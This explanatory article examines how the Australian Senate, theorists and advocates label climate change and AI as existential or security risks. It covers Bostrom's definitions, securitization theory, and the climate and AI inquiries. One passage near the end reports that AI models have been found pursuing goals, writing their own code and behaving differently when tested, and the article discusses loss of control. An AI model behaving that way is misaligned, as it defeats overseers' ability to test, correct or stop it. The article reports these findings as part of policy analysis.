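# How governments label climate change and AI as existential or security risks

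## What "existential risk" and "security risk" mean in policy

Governments, parliaments and international bodies have described climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) as "existential", as matters of security, or as both. Climate change here means the long-term warming of the planet, caused mainly by greenhouse gases from burning coal, oil and gas. AI means computer systems that do work which once needed human intelligence, such as writing, programming and planning. The two have little in common as physical and technical problems, but politicians describe them in the same terms, often without saying what those terms commit them to.

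An existential risk, in the strict sense, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A security risk is a danger that a government assigns to its defence, intelligence or emergency bodies, or ranks with the dangers they handle. Terrorism is a security risk in most countries because of who in government handles it, even though it doesn't threaten humanity's survival. An asteroid several kilometres across could cause human extinction, so it would be an existential risk even if no ministry were responsible for it. Officials can apply both labels to a danger that later turns out to be small, so the labels are not evidence of how serious a danger is.

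### Bostrom's definition

The strict sense of "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by scope (one person, a local group, or everyone) and intensity (endurable or terminal). For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. They could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

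Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013) reworded this definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. In the new version, an existential risk threatens intelligent life from Earth with premature extinction or with "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An Australian Senate committee later used this wording in a report on climate change. Because the definition includes the word "desirable", anyone deciding whether humanity has lost its potential has to judge which futures are worth having.

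The definition also reaches well beyond extinction. Bostrom distinguishes four classes:

- human extinction;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches the technology it could have reached;
- flawed realization, in which it gets there in an irremediably bad form;
- subsequent ruination, in which it gets there in good shape and then loses everything.

A collapse of civilization would count as stagnation if humanity never recovered, even if millions of people survived. A risk of very large harm from which humanity could recover is usually called a catastrophic risk instead, however many people would die.

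Bostrom treats probability as separate from the definition of existential risk, and means by it the best estimate given what people know at the time. One of the 2002 examples is the first atomic bomb test, which some people worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could rule the outcome out at the time. A government can therefore correctly call something an existential risk even if it was never going to happen. In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the overall chance of existential disaster below 25 percent. In the 2013 article he reported 10 to 20 percent for this century as fairly typical among people who had studied the matter, and conceded that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgement.

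Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk should come first, even though the danger is uncertain, because so many future lives are at stake. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length could still follow. Lowering the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would save 100 million lives in expectation. From this Bostrom derives a rule of thumb he calls "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The argument works only if the value of lives adds up, and if a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. A finance ministry that discounts the future, or a voter who cares mostly about people now alive, can therefore accept Bostrom's definition of existential risk but reject this argument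 for putting it first.

The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), the Oxford centre where Bostrom worked, made a simpler, less philosophical argument that small yearly probabilities add up. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year becomes nearly one in ten over a century. The institute added that protection against such disasters is a global public good. Every country benefits no matter who pays, so each tends to spend too little.

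Bostrom's 2002 lists of risks include both climate change and AI. Bostrom classes "moderate global warming" as endurable rather than existential, but includes runaway warming, in which the release of greenhouse gases feeds on itself as it may have done on Venus, among the possible causes of extinction. He also lists ecological destruction among the things that might stop a collapsed civilization from rebuilding. Badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than people that pursues a mistaken goal, ranks fourth among the extinction causes, and runaway warming ranks last. Bostrom ordered that list roughly by probability and offered the order only as a basis for discussion. The ranking is one philosopher's judgement, and both climate science and AI have changed since he made it.

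Bostrom's sorting is more useful than his ranking because it classifies outcomes rather than topics. Two degrees of warming and a self-reinforcing greenhouse effect belong in different categories, as do a fraudster's AI-written email and a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Whether climate change or AI is existential therefore depends on which outcome the speaker means. Bostrom's "endurable" category includes outcomes as severe as a conventional world war.

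### When a state or a people may cease to exist

Heads of government seldom have this grid in mind when they speak of existential threats. In politics, an existential threat is a danger to the survival of a particular state, people or way of life, even if it does not endanger humanity.

An atoll state is a country of low coral islands a few metres above the sea. If rising water ruins its land and wells, the state may lose its territory and its people may scatter. For the islanders, no loss could be greater. On Bostrom's first grid, this loss is local and terminal, but it is not an existential risk because some eight billion other people would live on. The classification also depends on whether it is applied to the islanders or to their state. If the islanders resettle abroad and live well, the loss may be endurable for each of them even though their country no longer exists.

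An existential catastrophe might also leave every existing nation in place. One example is permanent stagnation under a stable worldwide regime that blocks technological progress forever.

Both usages are acceptable, and the islanders' is arguably closer to ordinary English. Speakers go wrong when they offer proof of one kind of risk as proof of the other. Even the certain loss of an atoll does not show that humanity could die out, and a small chance of human extinction is no reason to expect that any given country will vanish.

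The survival of a state and the survival of humanity can conflict. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) distinguishes national security from "existential security", which concerns humanity's survival and guards against the collapse of advanced civilization. Discussing nuclear weapons, which states keep for their own protection, Lewis-Jones argues that states that neglect humanity's survival will eventually undermine their own. Human security, an idea that United Nations reports on human development spread in the 1990s, focuses on protecting individuals, whereas older doctrine focused on the state. The University of Tübingen's *Changing Concepts of Security* explains that climate change is a security issue on this view because its effects may threaten the lives of individuals, communities or humanity as a whole at least as much as military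 dangers do.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

Older security studies assumed that armies and weapons were threats and examined how states responded to them. In the late 1980s, a group that became known as the Copenhagen School began studying how an issue comes to count as a matter of security, a process they called securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). The theory describes securitization in five steps.

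1. A speaker with enough standing to get a hearing, such as a prime minister or a general, takes up the issue.
2. The speaker points to something valuable that needs protection. Scholars call this the referent object. It is often the state, but it may be a culture, an economy or a species.
3. The speaker claims that the danger threatens the survival of that thing, and that ordinary politics will not save it.
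4. An audience accepts the claim. Until then there is only a "securitizing move", that is, an attempt.
5. Acceptance allows exceptional measures, which the audience would otherwise not have put up with. Emergency powers, secrecy and the use of force are typical.

Buzan and Wæver call securitization "a successful speech act" (quoted in Stritzel 2007). A speech act is an utterance that does something besides describing, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. Similarly, when a leader says "this is a threat to our survival" and the country accepts it, that changes what the government may do, even though the danger itself has not changed.

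Securitization theorists also use the word "existential", which causes a good deal of confusion. Bostrom uses it only for threats to humanity, whereas in securitization theory it can describe a threat to anything that a community values enough. A minister who calls a danger existential may be using the ordinary language of national security, without thinking of extinction.

The theory's weak point is its account of the audience. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), a survey of the research, collects complaints that the 1998 book leaves unclear who has to agree and how anyone could tell that they have. One scholar proposes a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees. Another divides the audience into the public, elites, technical officials and scientists, each with its own expectations. The survey's most instructive case is the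 British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair, then prime minister, failed to win the public's moral support, but Parliament gave him a formal mandate, which was enough for war. A warning about climate change or AI may likewise persuade scientists and voters but not the body that controls spending.

Scholars also disagree on whether securitization succeeds once an audience would support special measures, or only once a government takes them. In *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, Vuori (2024) describes this dispute and distinguishes between the perception of a threat, the speech that gives it security status, and the action that follows. Any of these can occur without the others. For example, a government may prepare for floods without calling them a security matter, or declare an emergency and do very little.

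These theorists treat whether a threat is real as a separate question, but they prefer that issues not be handled as security matters. Wæver recommended "less security, more politics" because security language cuts debate short and gives more power to those who already have it. The reverse process, in which an issue loses its security status, is called desecuritization. It can happen because someone has solved the problem, another threat has taken its place, or officials have stopped mentioning it, so an issue that drops out of security documents may be no less dangerous than before.

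### Security as office routine

Much security work involves neither the speech nor the emergency that the five steps suggest. Bourbeau (2014), in *Moving Forward Together*, contrasts the Copenhagen "logic of exception" with a "logic of routine", whose central figure is the political sociologist Didier Bigo. For Bigo, security consists largely of mundane decisions by police, border officials and other professionals, and need not concern survival or even urgency. In his account, these professionals spread a sense of unease and so confirm their own role as protectors.

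Bourbeau finds both accounts incomplete. Scholars who look only for exceptional moments miss what builds up gradually between them. Those who look only at routine struggle to explain change and give little guidance on how to distinguish a security practice from any other administrative practice. A speech may start the process and office routine then entrench it, or officials may have worked on an issue for years before a politician's speech justifies that work. In migration, Bourbeau's own field, speeches sometimes only legitimized what officials were already doing.

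For climate change and AI, the routine side is easy to overlook and probably matters a great deal. A paragraph in an annual threat assessment, a new desk in a defence ministry or a standing arrangement to test AI models before release involves no emergency powers, yet each puts the issue in the hands of security officials. The definition of a security risk given at the start covers such cases, and it at least roughly meets Bourbeau's difficulty because it depends on which institution does the work. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, argues that securitization theory explains well how AI reached the security agenda but is much less good at explaining what officials do with it afterwards. Governments that describe the dangers of AI in similar words handle them in different ways. In China, for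 instance, officials treat them as challenges to social stability and national development.

### Threat multipliers

Some security claims describe a threat multiplier rather than a threat to survival. A threat multiplier makes existing dangers such as conflict, hunger or displacement worse without being their sole cause. The term comes up mainly in the debate on climate change. For example, a drought might strike a region where armed groups already fight over land and water. Harvests fail, food prices rise, families move, and the armed groups find recruits more easily. Warming may have made the drought more likely or more severe, but the weapons, the grievances and the weak government were there before.

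This claim requires less proof than a claim about extinction. The speaker has to show only that warming added to the harm, but that still means estimating how much, and separating its share from that of bad government or an old feud. As the metaphor of multiplication implies, the effect should be large where the risk of violence is already high and small where it is near zero, so a peaceful, well-run country may avoid violence in a drought that leads to fighting elsewhere. Some claims about AI have the same form. For example, a model that helps an unskilled person write malicious code worsens the existing danger of hacking.

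Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, distinguish threats from risks. A threat implies a direct causal chain that ends in harm, while a risk concerns the conditions that make future harm possible, and it can be distant and uncertain. Threat multipliers are mostly risks in this sense. Hobson and Corry see a danger in treating them as threats, because conditions that might lead to harm are everywhere and measures against them can spread without any natural limit.

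### Humanity as the thing that needs protection

Securitization theory developed around states. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, introduced the term macrosecuritization for securitization above that level. The most useful sense for climate change and AI is a narrow one, in which humanity as a whole needs protection rather than one state. The original usage is wider. Vuori applies the term to anything beyond the nation or the region, which includes the Cold War because each camp claimed to defend a way of life for all mankind. Buzan and Wæver's other examples were the campaign against nuclear weapons, the "war on terror" and climate change.

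Vuori thinks climate change long fit awkwardly on that list. Leaders put it on the world's agenda and described it in increasingly apocalyptic terms, but the measures they proposed mostly stayed within regular politics. The law may be part of the reason. Many states give officials extra legal powers in a national emergency, but an international declaration of a climate emergency gives no comparable powers and mainly shows that the declarers take the matter seriously. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, judge that no attempt to macrosecuritize either climate change or nuclear weapons has yet succeeded. In his dissertation, summarized on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, the political scientist Nathan Sears traced such failures mainly to rivalry between great powers.

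It is also unclear who speaks for humanity. A state that securitizes an issue at home has a government, a public and a legislature, however badly they work, but humanity as a whole has none of these. Hobson and Corry warn that a powerful group may present its own interests as everyone's, and that talk of a single endangered humanity hides how unequally people cause extreme risks and suffer from them.

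The best-known attempt of this kind for AI is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organization in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders of Meta did not sign. The organizers kept the statement short to open up discussion, because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to a short preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

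The sentence does not name climate change, although climate scientists were among the signatories. This omission means little, because "such as" introduces examples and the signatories did not say that warming mattered less. But they did compare AI with two dangers that governments already handle with emergency plans and armed forces.

"Mitigating" here means reducing the risk. Readers from climate policy may misread it, because in that field mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, as opposed to adaptation, which means adjusting to the warming that occurs. "Extinction" is narrower than Bostrom's term "existential risk" because it excludes every future in which people survive with their prospects ruined.

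Measured against the five steps, the statement is a securitizing move with several parts missing. Its speakers have high scientific and commercial standing, though none of those featured in the press release held government office. Humanity is the referent object, and extinction is the danger. The signatories gave no probability, date or explanation of how extinction would happen, and they asked for no particular measure. This made the statement easy to sign for people who agreed on little else. The press release went further and described the coalition as "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems. The signatures show that these people, some of whom were building the technology, held this opinion in May 2023, which is useful to know but is not evidence of the danger.

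A sentence this short leaves almost everything to the governments that use it. E-International Relations, in an introduction to securitization theory for students, reduces the subject to asking for whom security is meant, from what, and by whom. For climate change and AI, we also need to ask what evidence supports the claim and what measures accompany the announcement. The speaker may want to protect islanders, the citizens of one country, or humanity. The threat may be higher seas or runaway warming, a cyberattack or a loss of control over AI. The evidence may be measurements, models, expert judgement, or only the speaker's authority.

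## Australia: a Senate inquiry on climate change and another on AI

Australia allows a fairly direct comparison because its Senate has held inquiries into both subjects. The climate inquiry ran from mid-2017 to May 2018 under the Coalition, a conservative alliance of the Liberal and National parties. The AI inquiry ran from March to November 2024 under Labor. In each inquiry, a committee of senators takes written submissions, questions witnesses in public and publishes a report with recommendations. Ministers are free to ignore these recommendations, so a committee can use a word like "existential" in its report without obliging anyone to act on it.

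### How "existential" entered the climate report

The Greens proposed the climate inquiry and the government called it unnecessary, according to a scholar writing in The Conversation. The Senate's Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade References Committee conducted the inquiry and reported on 17 May 2018. Its report describes climate change as "a current and existential national security risk" at the start of chapter 2. The report defines existential risk in Bostrom's strict sense, as a danger to humanity as a whole.

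Witnesses introduced the word "existential" to the inquiry. David Spratt, a climate campaigner who writes the blog Climate Code Red, credits three people with putting existential climate risk on its agenda: Mark Crosweller, who headed Emergency Management Australia, the government's disaster agency; Ian Dunlop, a former senior Shell executive who had advised an earlier Coalition government on emissions trading; and Sherri Goodman, a former American defence official whose visit to Australia in April 2017 Spratt describes as a catalyst for the inquiry. In his submission, the retired admiral Chris Barrie, a former chief of the Australian Defence Force, ranked global warming as the second-greatest threat to human life, after nuclear war.

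As Spratt quotes her, Goodman told the committee that governments' pledges under the 2015 Paris climate agreement would still lead to warming of 3°C or more, at which "some nations would cease to exist" and many others would struggle to remain viable. This is an existential threat in the political sense, because it threatens the survival of states, but it does not meet the report's own definition. Even the phrase "existential national security risk" mixes the two senses, since it applies a word about the whole species to the security of one country.

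Goodman, Barrie and others also called climate change a threat multiplier, so the report contains at least three claims: that warming makes conflict and hunger worse, that it could end some states, and that it could end humanity or ruin its future. The first had by far the widest support. The Conversation's author pointed out that none of the expert submissions disputed that climate change challenges Australia's security. But a witness could agree with that and still think human extinction extremely unlikely.

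Spratt did argue that climate change is an existential risk in the strict sense. He wrote that the Paris pledges implied more than 3°C of warming by 2100, or about 5°C with natural carbon-cycle feedbacks included, and that scientists thought 4°C or more could cut the world's population by 80 or 90 percent. Both steps are open to doubt. The 5°C figure depends on the strength of the feedbacks, and the terms of reference for another Senate climate inquiry, begun in 2025, put the world on track for 2.6 to 3.1°C. A 90 percent loss would still leave about 800 million people alive. Under the definition in the Senate's report, that would be existential only if the survivors could never recover, and Spratt gave no argument on that point.

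The word "existential" does not reappear in the committee's conclusions. In chapter 6, the committee writes that "the consensus from the evidence" is that climate change is "exacerbating threats and ...". This is the threat multiplier claim, which the witnesses shared and the evidence could support. Readers can therefore quote chapter 2 to present the report as a warning of extinction, or chapter 6 to present it as fairly conventional defence analysis.

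### What the committee asked for

The committee made eleven recommendations. The main ones were:

- a white paper on climate security, or a similar planning document, to guide the whole government;
- a climate security post in the Home Affairs portfolio, to oversee the response inside Australia;
- a senior post in the Department of Defence to plan and manage disaster relief at home and abroad;
- targets for cutting the emissions from Defence's own energy use;
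- publication of Defence's existing studies of the climate risk to its property;
- more knowledge of climate security inside the national security agencies;
- more money for adaptation and disaster preparation abroad, on top of the existing aid budget, "to the extent that financial circumstances allow".

This focus on Defence had practical reasons. Defence is Australia's largest landowner, and many of its sites are exposed to heat and rising seas. Its equipment will have to work at higher temperatures, perhaps on different fuels. The armed forces were already doing more and more relief work after cyclones and floods, although the department told the committee that the forces had not been set up for it.

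These recommendations are all ordinary administration, and nobody on the committee proposed the emergency powers or suspension of normal politics that securitization theorists would expect once an audience had accepted a threat to survival. The recommendations fit the definition of a security risk well, because they hand parts of the problem to defence and security officials, but they fit the definition of existential risk badly. The senators accepted that every department and level of government needed to help cut greenhouse gas emissions, a finding that a writer in The Conversation thought surprising but welcome. Yet they recommended emissions targets for only one department and none for the country, and they made help for Australia's poorer neighbours depend on the state of the budget.

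The Coalition senators objected even to this, generally holding that existing arrangements were sufficient. A writer in The Conversation expected the report to change "potentially, not much", since governments can set aside the findings of a Senate inquiry and do so more readily when the opposition or the Greens have asked for it. The same writer had found defence officials increasingly aware of the need to plan but reluctant to say so in public because climate politics in Australia was so toxic. The Strategist, a defence policy website, published a more hopeful response, titled *Senate report on climate change and national security offers opportunities for Defence* (2018).

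Spratt, by contrast, praised the senators for having "broken the ice" by using the word "existential", but complained that their recommendations lacked urgency. If the danger was existential and current, he argued, the government was adding to it every day by expanding the use of fossil fuels, and the committee's recommendations should have matched its diagnosis. Ordinary risk management relies on learning from failure, which is impossible when the first failure is final. Bostrom had made the same argument in 2002.

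Spratt is right that the committee's remedies do not match its diagnosis. A committee that seriously believed extinction was a real risk would hardly have settled for a white paper and some new posts. It could resolve the mismatch by strengthening the remedies or by deciding that the word "existential" went further than the evidence, and the wording of chapter 6 suggests that most of these senators were closer to the second view. They also had a political reason for caution, because the report was a consensus document, which an article in The Conversation counted among its strengths. Senators from parties that had fought bitterly over emissions could agree on disaster relief much more easily than on coal.

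### From a witness's phrase to a parliamentary finding

A year later, in May 2019, the Breakthrough National Centre for Climate Restoration, a think tank in Melbourne, published a paper by Spratt and Dunlop on existential climate risk. Barrie wrote the foreword, which a blogger reprinted as *That Report* (2019). The foreword said that the Senate inquiry "found" climate change to be a current and existential national security risk, which gave the phrase more authority than the senators had given it. Barrie also attached the definition about the extinction of intelligent life.

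The words are in the Senate report, but "found" implies that the senators had weighed the evidence for extinction and reached a view on it, and their conclusions contain no such judgement. Dunlop had helped to put existential risk before the inquiry, and Barrie had made a submission to it. When they and Spratt cited the Senate in 2019, they were partly citing their own side's evidence, repeated in a parliamentary report. The witnesses, the Senate report and the 2019 paper largely repeat the same opinion, so they are not three independent sources.

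The 2019 paper also went further by claiming that climate change is now a "near- to mid-term existential threat to human civilisation", words that appear in the title of a notice of the paper by the Center for Climate & Security, an American policy institute (*Report from Down Under*, 2019). To support this claim, Spratt and Dunlop described a scenario thirty years ahead. Military planners often use scenarios to think about what might follow if certain things happen, but a scenario does not give the probability that they will.

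### A secret assessment and a public one

Barrie became chair of the Australian Security Leaders Climate Group, made up of former senior military and intelligence officials. Before the 2022 election, the group proposed a national assessment of climate security risk, and Labor, then in opposition, adopted the proposal as policy. Labor won the election, and according to Barrie's evidence in the Senate Environment and Communications References Committee's *Climate Risk Assessment* (2025), the policy led to two documents. The Office of National Intelligence, which advises the prime minister, assessed the threats from outside Australia. The Australian Climate Service, a government body that draws on the country's weather, science, statistics and mapping agencies, later assessed the risks inside it.

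The intelligence office delivered its work in December 2022, and the government classified it. The work was meant to inform the Defence Strategic Review, a broad examination of the armed forces whose public version appeared in April 2023. The reviewers called climate change a national security issue and concluded that troops should be a last resort in emergencies at home, because they worried that a growing number of disasters would distract the forces from defending the country. Five years earlier, the Senate committee had asked Defence to appoint a senior leader for disaster relief.

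In *Climate disruption, not China, is the key security threat facing Australia*, Spratt (2026) calls the 2023 review's treatment of climate change "cursory at best" and says the same of the 2024 and 2026 National Defence Strategies. He says the 2026 document has no strategy for systemic climate risks. Spratt makes these judgements as an advocate, in a submission to a public inquiry into AUKUS, the pact under which Australia is to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help.

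Six members of parliament, all Greens or independents, joined Barrie in demanding a declassified version of the intelligence assessment, The Canberra Times reported. When two senators moved to have the document tabled, Labor and the Coalition voted together to stop them. On 9 December 2024 the government briefed independent members on the assessment's contents. One of them, Senator David Pocock, called what he heard "frankly terrifying".

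Spratt thinks the reason for the secrecy is obvious. Australia exports large quantities of coal and gas, and he believes the assessment would have made approving new projects look indefensible. Labor senators gave a different explanation in the 2025 Senate report, saying that for national security reasons no government had ever released an intelligence report of this kind. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. Spratt also assumes that the findings resembled those of a 2021 study by the London think tank Chatham House, which warned of falling crop yields and conflict. He may be right, but neither his guess about a secret document nor a senator's alarm at it adds to the public evidence.

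The secrecy also weakens the security case that the assessment was supposed to make. Spratt writes that the government "securitised" the document, meaning that officials kept it secret. Securitization in the Copenhagen School's sense requires almost the opposite, because an audience has to hear a claim before it can accept it. The Security Leaders group made a similar point to the Senate in 2025, arguing that governments had spoken openly about cyberattacks, COVID-19 and rogue states to win support for measures against them, but had not done so for climate change.

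The public assessment took longer. The Australian Climate Service's *Australia's National Climate Risk Assessment* (2025) was published on 15 September 2025, one day before a Senate committee was due to hold a hearing on the delay in its release. More than 350 people worked on it, including about 250 technical and scientific experts, with $22.9 million in funding over two years. (Sums in this section are in Australian dollars.) They first surveyed the literature and held expert workshops to identify 56 nationally significant risks. They then studied eleven of these in more depth, under global warming of 1.5, 2 and 3°C, and combined the results into ratings for the main systems of Australian life. The Senate committee's report gives the ratings as follows.

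| System | Risk now | Risk by 2050 | Confidence in the 2050 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural environment | high–very high | severe | medium |
| Defence and national security | high | very high–severe | medium |
| Health and social support | moderate–high | severe | medium |
| Primary industries and food | moderate–high | high–very high | medium |
| Communities | moderate | very high–severe | high |
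| Economy, trade and finance | moderate | very high | low–medium |
| Infrastructure and buildings | low–moderate | high–very high | medium |

An eighth system, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples, received no rating, although the experts identified seven nationally significant risks to it.

Defence and national security has the second-highest rating today. The rating reflects the rising cost of disaster recovery, broken supply chains, displaced communities and growing demands on emergency services, and has little to do with enemies or wars. The assessment covered only domestic risks, so it left out the foreign conflicts that most worried the witnesses in 2018. The secret document presumably covers those.

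"Severe", the highest rating on the scale, means widespread impacts across several states that severely affect vulnerable communities and deepen existing inequalities. No rating stands for the collapse of the country or the end of humanity, so the ratings can neither confirm nor refute that climate change is existential in either sense. They do show that government scientists expect serious harm to nearly every part of Australian life within about 25 years. This finding is more limited than anything in the 2018 report, but much better documented. A senior climate official added at the hearing that cutting emissions could still avoid the worst of the harm.

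The assessment projected that under strong warming, deaths from heat would rise by 444 percent in Sydney and 423 percent in Darwin. Coalition senators complained that the Climate Service could not turn these percentages into numbers of deaths, and that it had modelled only one of the twelve factors it had identified as driving the risk. They also objected to an estimate of $571 billion in lost property value within five years, because it came from a 2019 report that the Treasury had not checked. These are fair questions, and a large percentage increase does mean little without its starting point, but they concern particular figures rather than the ratings as a whole. The same senators supported spending on adaptation.

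The Senate committee reported in December 2025. It described climate change as "one of the most significant threats facing Australia today" and said that no threat to the Australian people is more pressing. As in 2018, the word "existential" came from a witness. The Security Leaders group had called climate change an "existential threat to human civilisation", which the committee recorded but did not adopt. Its three recommendations are a legal duty to repeat the assessment within five years, a legal duty for the government to respond to it within three months, and publication of a declassified version of the intelligence report.

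Of the committee's six full members, only the chair, Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens, supported those three recommendations. The two Labor senators and three Coalition senators dissented from all of them. The Labor senators explicitly agreed that climate change was one of the most significant threats facing the country, but they did not accept that this called for a new law or the release of a secret report. They pointed to existing government action, including about $3.6 billion of investment in adaptation and resilience since 2022. A witness representing bushfire survivors objected that the new National Adaptation Plan, published on the same day as the assessment, had no funding of its own.

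In 2026 Spratt wrote that it was "no longer controversial" to call climate disruption an existential threat, since Pacific leaders, the UN Secretary-General, a former American defence secretary and Australia's own climate minister had all done so. But this shows only that the term has become common among prominent figures, and Pacific leaders have usually meant the survival of their own countries. Spratt adds that nobody calls China an existential risk, and concludes that Australia has its priorities in the wrong order. However, his own list of the gravest dangers includes weapons of mass destruction as well as artificial intelligence, and war with a nuclear-armed power such as China is one of the more likely ways Australians would face those weapons.

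### The inquiry into adopting AI

The Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024 to examine how Australia should take up the technology and what harm it might do. The terms of reference mentioned bias, discrimination, error, threats to democracy and damage to the environment. They did not mention extinction or loss of control, but they were broad enough for witnesses to raise both. The Center for AI Safety had published its statement on extinction less than a year earlier.

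An interim report in October 2024 dealt with elections. The final report followed in November, with thirteen recommendations.

Four of the recommendations concerned a new law. The committee wanted dedicated, economy-wide legislation for high-risk uses of AI, the most far-reaching of three options the government had put out for consultation that September. The law would define "high-risk" by general principles, supplemented by a list of examples, and would cover uses of AI that affect people's rights at work. The committee also wanted the list to include general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

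The other nine concerned more familiar interests. One asked for more support for Australian AI development. Two dealt with workplace safety and consultation with employees and employers. Three sought transparency and payment for writers and artists whose work AI companies use to train their models. Two called for rules on automated decisions, partly in response to "Robodebt", a government scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients based on automated calculations. The last asked for a coordinated approach to the growth of data centres.

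None of the committee's thirteen recommendations dealt specifically with existential or catastrophic harm. The closest was the proposal to list general-purpose models as high-risk, which would have covered frontier AI. Most AI laws attach duties to particular uses, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, but this one would have attached them to the models themselves, however they were later used. People could support it because they were concerned about biased chatbot answers, companies training models on other people's novels, or a loss of control over AI. The law would be useful if AI could end humanity, but the committee could propose it without deciding whether that was possible.

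Coalition senators dissented. They spoke of national security more than the other senators did, and were the most wary of a broad new law. They considered AI a greater threat to cyber security, national security and democratic institutions than to the creative industries. They rejected the idea that every use of AI affecting people at work should count as high-risk, and wanted protections that would not hinder jobs and productivity. The Greens said in additional comments that the report did not go far enough.

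### The government's reply

The Parliament of Australia's *Government responses outstanding to committee reports* explains that governments must respond to a Senate committee's report within three months, under a 1973 resolution that successive governments have affirmed. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to the AI report on 1 April, about sixteen months after the report and four months after publishing a National AI Plan that had already settled most of the questions.

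The response opens by describing AI as a powerful general-purpose technology which, like electricity and the internet, can change productivity, business and public services. The government groups the recommendations by theme and describes its policies on each, so it seldom has to accept or reject a recommendation outright. It is clear enough, however, that there will be no dedicated AI act of the kind the committee recommended. "Established laws" on matters such as privacy, consumer protection and online safety will remain the foundation for dealing with the risks of AI.

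The response uses the word "security" but not "existential", "catastrophic" or "extinction". The Department of Home Affairs thinks it almost certain that AI will "amplify and reshape" existing dangers to Australia's national security, and possible that it will create new and unknown ones. The claim that AI will amplify existing dangers treats it as a threat multiplier, which is very close to what the senators concluded about the climate in 2018. Home Affairs leads policy on AI and national security, works on the problem with the intelligence and police agencies, and coordinates a group on AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms. AI is therefore a security risk in Australia by the definition used here. It became one through the allocation of work among departments, without a minister having to declare an emergency, much as Bigo's account of security as routine would predict.

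People who worry about loss of control have good reason to object to the comparison with electricity and the internet. Researchers have found AI models pursuing goals, writing their own code and behaving differently when tested, none of which an electricity grid does. The comparison draws attention to how widely a technology spreads and who gains from it, but does not help answer whether people could correct or stop a very capable system. It is also a poor argument for relying on existing law, because electricity is dangerous enough that governments license the people who install it and set standards for plugs.

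Before the 2025 election, the campaign group Australians for AI Safety asked in an open letter for an independent AI safety institute and an AI act with binding duties for AI developers and deployers. By April 2026 the government had funded an institute but rejected the act. The campaigners thought both were needed, because an institute can discover that a model is dangerous but someone must have the legal power to act.

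The government's case does have some merit. Many harms from AI, such as fraud, discrimination and faked sexual images, are already illegal or can be made so through small changes to existing laws, and Parliament made one such change in August 2024. The response also offers evidence on AI and elections, a concern the interim report had covered. After the 2025 federal election, a government taskforce assessed that AI had not interfered with the election's delivery and had probably not affected Australians' trust in the result. This is some evidence that existing institutions coped with one election, but it is a weak guide to the next, when the tools will be better, and it has no bearing on the risk of losing control of AI.

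Some of the evidence in the government's response was already out of date when the response was published. The government cited a study by Jobs and Skills Australia, a federal agency, as evidence that AI was unlikely to displace large numbers of workers soon. The study expected the largest effects on employment to be at least a decade away, but it assumed the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI first released in March 2023. A climate assessment can use three-year-old data with little loss of accuracy, but AI changes enough in three years to alter a study's conclusions.

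### What the AI Safety Institute does

The most concrete step in the response is the Australian AI Safety Institute. The government gave it $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and $7.9 million a year after that. It has three main tasks:

1. to monitor frontier AI models and test them for safety;
2. to pass on what it learns to ministers and regulators, so that laws and safeguards keep pace;
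3. to work with similar bodies abroad through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, of which Australia is a founding member.

The response states that the institute "will not be a regulator". If its staff found that a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon, they would report this to ministers and the relevant agencies, and the finding would have legal force only if one of them then acted under an existing law. The institute's work is harder because the companies that build the most capable models are mostly American or Chinese. A small institute in a country that mainly buys their products depends a good deal on their willingness to cooperate and on what its foreign partners choose to share.

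The institute's budget is also small, at roughly $7.5 million a year. The Climate Service spent more than that per year on the technical work for the climate risk assessment alone, and the same government response lists $1 billion for investment in critical technologies, including AI. These figures indicate that the government saw the safety of frontier AI as a matter for a small team of specialists within a policy that was mostly about growth. They do not measure how seriously ministers take each danger, because testing software and assessing climate risks across a continent cost different amounts.

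### Label, remedy and response compared

The 2018 climate inquiry used a stronger label than the AI inquiry but recommended milder remedies. Its senators published a definition of human extinction and asked for a planning document, some new posts, and emissions targets in one department. The senators on the AI inquiry, who treated AI mainly as a question of jobs, copyright and fairness, asked for a new law that would have bound companies across the economy.

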